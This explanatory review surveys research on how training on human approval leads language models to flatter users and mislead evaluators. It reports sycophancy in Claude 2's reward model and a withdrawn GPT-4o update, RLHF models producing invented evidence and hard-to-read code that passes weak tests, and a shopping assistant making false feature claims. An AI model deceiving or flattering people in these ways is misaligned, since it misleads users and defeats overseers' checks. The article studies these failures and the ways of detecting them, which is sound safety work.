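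The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on human choices, had a similar weakness. It scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by generating 4,096 attempts at each endorsement and using the one that a related reward model scored highest.

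Training on such scores made some kinds of flattery more common, but not all. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model more often praised work that users said they liked and more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues instead had an earlier model write 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. People give higher ratings for truth as well as for agreement, so the result depends on which of the two training increases more.

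### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model too agreeable, partly because users had approved of agreeable answers. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

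The tests before release did not prevent the mistake. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction. Approval was therefore part of both the training and the test, and a test based on users' approval is unlikely to catch a fault that users like.

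This is OpenAI's own account of a single release, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward. The account also concerns flattery more than factual errors. But it shows that the problem can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that a few experts were right to distrust the model even though the aggregate ratings favored it.

### Scores that rise without better answers

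A reward model's scores can also mislead developers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained small reward models on Anthropic's data after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping a tenth of the pairs lowered a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet swapping between a sixth and a third of the pairs, depending on the model, halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

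Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the unaltered data. When half the pairs had been swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, the top-scoring answer was no better than one picked at random. The faulty reward model's own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers grew. This happens with any scoring system, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, so a rising reward is not evidence that answers are improving.

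The faulty reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores, so its scores were not entirely random. Some preference for length can therefore appear in training even when the ratings contain none.

Wu's study also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected instead. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

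Wu concludes that the preferences behind RLHF are unstable, but the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an evaluator's fluent explanation is poor evidence that they checked the answer. Real rating systems record the original choice and do not swap it afterwards, and people who can defend either answer may still have had a good reason for their first choice.

### People's judgements before and after RLHF

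In a study presented at the AI conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's answers, which none of the work above did. They used two tasks where they knew the right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people need about 15 minutes to read that much text carefully. In the programming task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

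Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and dropped applicants who did poorly or simply agreed with the model during practice.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare AI models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This imitated a typical human check, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

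| | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, evaluators ended up making more wrong judgements than random guessing would have produced. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

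The evaluators worked as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540). But the answers had changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at first and the other by the end. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence in them was more persuasive. In one case, an evaluator cited invented economic statistics from the model's argument as the reason for agreeing with it.

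The programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. An outside check can therefore fail when training has rewarded the model for passing that kind of check.

The researchers also trained models on the correct answers instead of imitated human approval. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

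### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code had cut passages in the reading task to about a tenth of their average length during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

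The reward models had no access to the passages, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer, and the language model usually couldn't work it out. Training could still reward an argument for sounding good, so the language model could learn little from it except persuasion. When the critics repeated the original training, their models chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passages, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

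A further run kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the small decline in the original study must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Their results show that accuracy can improve under RLHF, but not whether wrong answers also became more convincing, and both could happen together. If accuracy is 72%, the hit rate is 80% and the false positive rate still rises to 70.2%, about a quarter of approved answers will be wrong. That is much less than 47%, but more than the 19% that the lower false positive rate would give.

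Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that evaluators in a hurry can't check a long document, so a reward model without the document is a reasonable imitation of them. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. Finally, they said that training software commonly shortens texts, especially at organisations with less computing power than the largest laboratories.

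### How much of the finding remains

The reply is a fair defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, though the original paper should have said so. It is a weaker defence of hiding it from the language model, because a model that answers questions about a document normally has access to it, even if a hurried evaluator may not have read it. Hiding the text removes the model's most important alternative way to raise approval, which is to answer correctly.

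The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators who could see the full passages approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The reading experiments show what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its reward depends on how convincing it is. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation, or of how large the effect would be with a capable model and complete documents.

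The programming result is stronger, although the software also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Most descriptions were intact, and the reward was based on real tests, though easy ones. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

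A separate experiment suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a small model that acted as a shopping assistant, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often the assistant told the customer that it did:

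| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, which matters most here, the assistant had the information it needed to be honest, but after training it still made the false claim in about two thirds of cases. The probabilities the model gave to different answers suggest that it still kept track of the facts but reported them less faithfully. The scenario created an unusually direct conflict between honesty and pleasing the customer, and the study counted false claims without measuring how many people believed them. It adds evidence that the incentive exists but doesn't estimate how strong it is in current commercial models.

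### Public leaderboards

Some public leaderboards also rank AI models by human approval. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Developers cite the rankings in advertising and can also train on the votes. Wen and colleagues did this, and they warn that such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison.

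Hiding the models' names prevents a famous brand from influencing the vote, but voters can still see differences in style. In 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for features such as answer length, headings, lists and bold text. Like the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, the correction uses a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affects votes in general. It then removes that effect from the ratings.

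Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If its answers are usually longer, and that difference in length normally multiplies the odds of winning by 1.3, the odds corrected for length are 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.15 to 1. The model's expected share of votes falls to 54%.

The correction makes it harder to raise a model's ranking by padding its answers, but it can be unfair to a model whose answers are longer because they contain a necessary step. It also covers only the features that the operators measure. An invented statistic adds no headings and hardly any length, so any votes it wins still count in the corrected rating. A developer who trains on the uncorrected votes will still reward the model for length and formatting.

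Some votes reflect correctness. A programmer who asks for code can run both versions before choosing, and a biologist who asks about horseshoe crabs will notice the error about cobalt. Other voters ask because they don't know the answer, so they choose the response that sounds better. Both kinds of vote count equally in the ratings.

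## How to make human evaluation depend on correctness

An approval rate depends on both how often a model is right and how convincing its mistakes are. To separate the two, developers have to find out how well their evaluators recognise a right answer.

### Testing the evaluators

Developers can mix answers they already know to be right or wrong into the evaluators' ordinary work, without marking them. The share of the right ones that evaluators approve gives an estimate of the hit rate, and the share of the wrong ones gives an estimate of the false positive rate. Rearranging the approval equation then gives the model's accuracy on the other answers:

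accuracy = (approval − false positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test miscounts the people who have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that judge other models' answers. The arithmetic is the same for human evaluators.

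Suppose evaluators approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. An approval rate of 74% then implies an accuracy of (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50), or 60%. If a new version of the model gives more convincing wrong answers, evaluators will approve more than 50% of them, and a calculation using the old rates will overstate its accuracy. Developers therefore need to measure the rates again for each version.

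The correction works badly when the hit rate and the false positive rate are close, because it divides by the difference between them. The table uses the false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured before and after RLHF, with an assumed hit rate of 80%. The last column gives the margin of error from Lee and colleagues' formula, assuming that the model is right half the time, that half of the known answers are right, and that the approval rate is exact.

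| False positive rate | Effect of a two-point error in approval | Judgements of known answers needed for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 46.7% | 6 points | about 2,800 |
| 70.2% | 20 points | about 30,000 |

If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and no number of ratings will reveal the accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge who does better than random guessing.

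Correcting two models' scores with the same rates can make a wrong ranking worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, partly because that judge could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both scores with the same rates put Gemma 3 33 points behind. Using separate rates for each model gave an estimated gap near zero, with an interval from Gemma 3 being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

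Another method, PPI++, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by too much (14.9 points). It starts with the model's accuracy on a sample of answers known to be right or wrong, then adjusts it if the judge approves a larger or smaller share of the remaining answers than of the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge's verdicts are less related to correctness, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. When evaluators are very poor, careful checks of a few hundred answers may be more useful than many ordinary ratings.

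### Planted errors that resemble real ones

The correction also fails if the planted errors are easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 78%. If evaluators approve only 40% of the planted errors, the formula gives an accuracy of 76%. If they approve 70% of the planted errors, it gives 40%.

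Both of the usual ways to collect errors leave out natural errors that every rater missed, which are the ones that raise a false positive rate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, used two sets of faulty programs. In one, contractors had inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and tried to make sure that an AI reviewer sometimes missed them. The other contained ChatGPT's own bugs that earlier raters had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and they were harder for people to find because a rater had already caught each of the natural ones.

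Planted errors can also look out of place. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI inserted contradictions into research papers to test automated reviewers. People who read 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. An evaluator could notice the poor fit and reject the passage without understanding the error.

Developers can get better test items by randomly sampling the model's own answers and having experts check them by slower means, such as a long test run or a day of work. They have to draw a new sample after each round of training, because training changes the errors the model makes. After evaluators judge an item, developers can also tell them the right answer. This kind of feedback helped people discount a bad adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

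### More time, more knowledge and hidden names

Aids for evaluators are useful if they let people check an answer without relying on how it sounds. Otherwise they may only add more plausible text. Extra time helps if the evaluator can use it to check the answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about short stories that most people had got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, but everyone had got right with unlimited time. The question-setters had chosen the questions for that reason, so they exaggerate the benefit of time. But they show that time can help a great deal when the answer is in a text the evaluator can read.

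The code reviewers whom McAleese and colleagues studied missed many of the bugs inserted into programs, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, could run it and look things up, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. AI reviewers caught many more. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they lacked specific knowledge, for instance of a particular software library.

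An employer looking for subject experts has to define the subject narrowly. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, and they doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. On the knowledge-check view, a physicist from the wrong specialty would notice some errors that a lay reader would miss, but might find a wrong answer just as plausible as the lay reader would.

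Practice may partly make up for a lack of expertise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, paid people to research online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third. Both rounds drew on the same pool of people, but some of the rise may have come from a change in which of them took part.

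Combining several verdicts also helped. In the first round, the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But a majority vote reduces errors only when most evaluators would get the item right. If five evaluators decide independently and each has a 30% chance of approving a given wrong answer, the majority will approve it 16% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will approve it 68% of the time. Adding evaluators therefore makes the result worse for errors that convince most people.

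Hiding who wrote an answer is an easy precaution that removes bias from source labels, but it gives the evaluator no new information about whether the answer is right. McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each code review from the people who rated it. They also found that contractors who knowingly rated their own bug descriptions usually gave them higher marks than independent raters did.

### Source passages and AI explanations

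An evaluator who lacks the knowledge to test a claim can use evidence someone else has found. Researchers have compared giving evaluators passages from a source with giving them an AI's explanation of why an answer is right or wrong.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those paragraphs, or both. A last group saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly:

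| What people saw | When the ordinary explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with paragraphs (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. By these figures, explanations are better overall only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. Even then, they make people worse at catching the claims that the AI gets wrong.

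Giving people the paragraphs along with the explanation did not clearly protect them from wrong explanations, although they spent as long on each claim as people who had only the paragraphs. When people with only an explanation resisted a wrong one, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Contradictions are probably a less useful warning with current models, which write more coherently than GPT-3.5.

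Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested similar aids on a task closer to evaluating AI output. They asked 162 Americans to check 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong ones that the researchers had planted. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and the third saw an AI's explanation. The hit rates and false positive rates below are calculated from the accuracy and approval rates that the researchers report.

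| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at that column might choose the explanations because they were fastest. But people approved more than twice as many wrong answers with the explanations as with the full article. Overall accuracy obscures this because most of the answers were right, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 70%.

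The experiment was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had told that AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected. An AI that checked the answers would do less harm. But one that makes the same mistakes as the model under evaluation could do nearly as much, because it would judge the wrong answers correct and argue for them.

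Short excerpts can leave out information the reader needs. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over people with three paragraphs could have been due to chance. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help for people judging the sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about. Search results with selected quotations were the only kind that significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw its evidence but not its verdict judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy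 to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

Dividing the work gave the best overall result. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people who saw the quotations decided the rest. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. By the third round, however, the more practised evaluators no longer gained from the quotations, perhaps because they had learned to find the evidence themselves. Seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now made them less accurate than having no help.

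### AI critics

A critic is a model used to find faults in another model's answer. Its criticisms are also AI-written, but a specific one can give the evaluator something to check. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it did this by checking whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The criticism from CriticGPT, a critic trained by OpenAI, was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. An evaluator can confirm this by trying a file in a folder called "/safedir2".

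On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. That figure measures approval, so the number of planted bugs a critic finds is better evidence. CriticGPT did well there too, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which suggests they checked at least some of its comments. These results are from 2024, and both the critics and the programs they review have changed a great deal since then.

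A critic can also learn to persuade. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. When the same model also learned to criticise its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known correct answers brought accuracy to 77.3%.

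The critic helped only because the researchers penalised it for exceeding a word limit, which was never more than 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The judge was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a critic would learn to mislead people. But people also find long answers more convincing, so a developer who rewards a critic for persuading people should expect the same problem.

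### Debate between advisers

In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The method relies on lying being harder than exposing a lie. Michael and colleagues tested it with 19 people, mostly members of a university debating team. The debaters could read a short story, but the judge could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

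The debaters could support their arguments with short quotes from the story, and the software showed the judges that each quote was genuine. If one debater ignored an inconvenient passage, the other could quote it. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate worked no better than a single adviser. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

Later work with stronger models gave more support to the idea. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), stronger single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advisers were right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan's group also found that optimising debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. The debaters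 could again quote from a text that the judge could not see.

Debate helps less when it doesn't give the judge access to hidden evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller in experiments on mathematics, coding and logic. Jain and colleagues tested a short debate as one of nine kinds of help. It didn't improve people's judgments when the AI's verdict was right or worsen them when the verdict was wrong, possibly because people ignored the debate.

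Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views, 8.6% of judgements changed from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after advice from a single adviser. In the second experiment, Carro and colleagues chose scientific developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser.

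That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The judges in the debate group also started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% if the debate had only confused them into guessing. After the debates, confident judgements were more likely to be right. In the debate groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% among the 28% made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. An evaluation form could use this by offering an "I can't tell" option and sending the uncertain cases to somebody who can check them.

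### Program tests and computer-checked proofs

Developers can check some answers directly instead of relying on an evaluator's impression. For example, they can run a program on many inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The tests are independent checks only if they cover different ways to fail. Suppose an incorrect program has an 80% chance of passing each of ten tests. Its chance of passing all ten is about 11% if the tests cover unrelated faults, but about 80% if they are all versions of the same easy case. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests but were still incorrect, so developers also need tests that weren't used in training.

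Chandra and colleagues made physics problems testable in a similar way. Physicists can write the same formula in many forms, which makes it hard for software to compare two answers. One problem was to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light in a solid. The researchers specified the axion's mass and speed and the solid's properties, so the answer became a pair of numbers that were hard to guess. This tests only the final result, and *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, warns that a matching number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid.

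Checking a proof by computer does test the argument. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds or on whether a person or an AI wrote it. An evaluator doesn't have to read the proof, which may be too long for anyone to follow.

A person has to read the theorem, because the software cannot check whether it states what its author meant to prove. Suppose the goal is to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that deletes the whole list satisfies this, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A theorem can also be true because it applies to nothing,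 like the claim that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square.

Famous results need the same care. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof with the solution. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the proof involves a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. Someone who thought the theorem was about a fluid with no such force would be wrong, even though every step of the proof is correct.

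Formal checking therefore replaces a long judgement with a shorter one about whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Evaluators can still get this wrong, because a plausible statement may look right to a reader who doesn't know the formal language. They can test a statement by checking whether it holds in simple cases where they know the answer, such as the empty list.

### Correct answers marked wrong

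An evaluation can also fail by rejecting right answers, and this matters more as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, they will reject 98 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of every 1,000. About nine in ten rejections will be mistakes, and the model's approval rate will be 89%, below its accuracy of 98%. Lee and colleagues show that approval overstates accuracy for weak models and understates it for strong ones. With the evaluators in this example, approval matches accuracy when the model is right about 83% of the time.

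Experts who write the answers for a test can make the same mistake. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's solutions wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted each of the choices the models had made. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty evaluations when experts re-marked physics tests.

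Errors like these also distort measurements of evaluators' accuracy. If ten of 100 planted "wrong" answers are really right, evaluators who approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones will seem to have a false positive rate of 45%. In training, a faulty answer key would penalise the model for being right and reward it for repeating the expert's mistake.

Rechecking only the answers that a model seems to have got wrong will not find every error in an answer key. If the model and the expert who wrote the key made the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody rechecks them. Developers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that agree. They should ask the second expert to solve each problem before seeing the model's solution, since a well-written solution could persuade an expert too.
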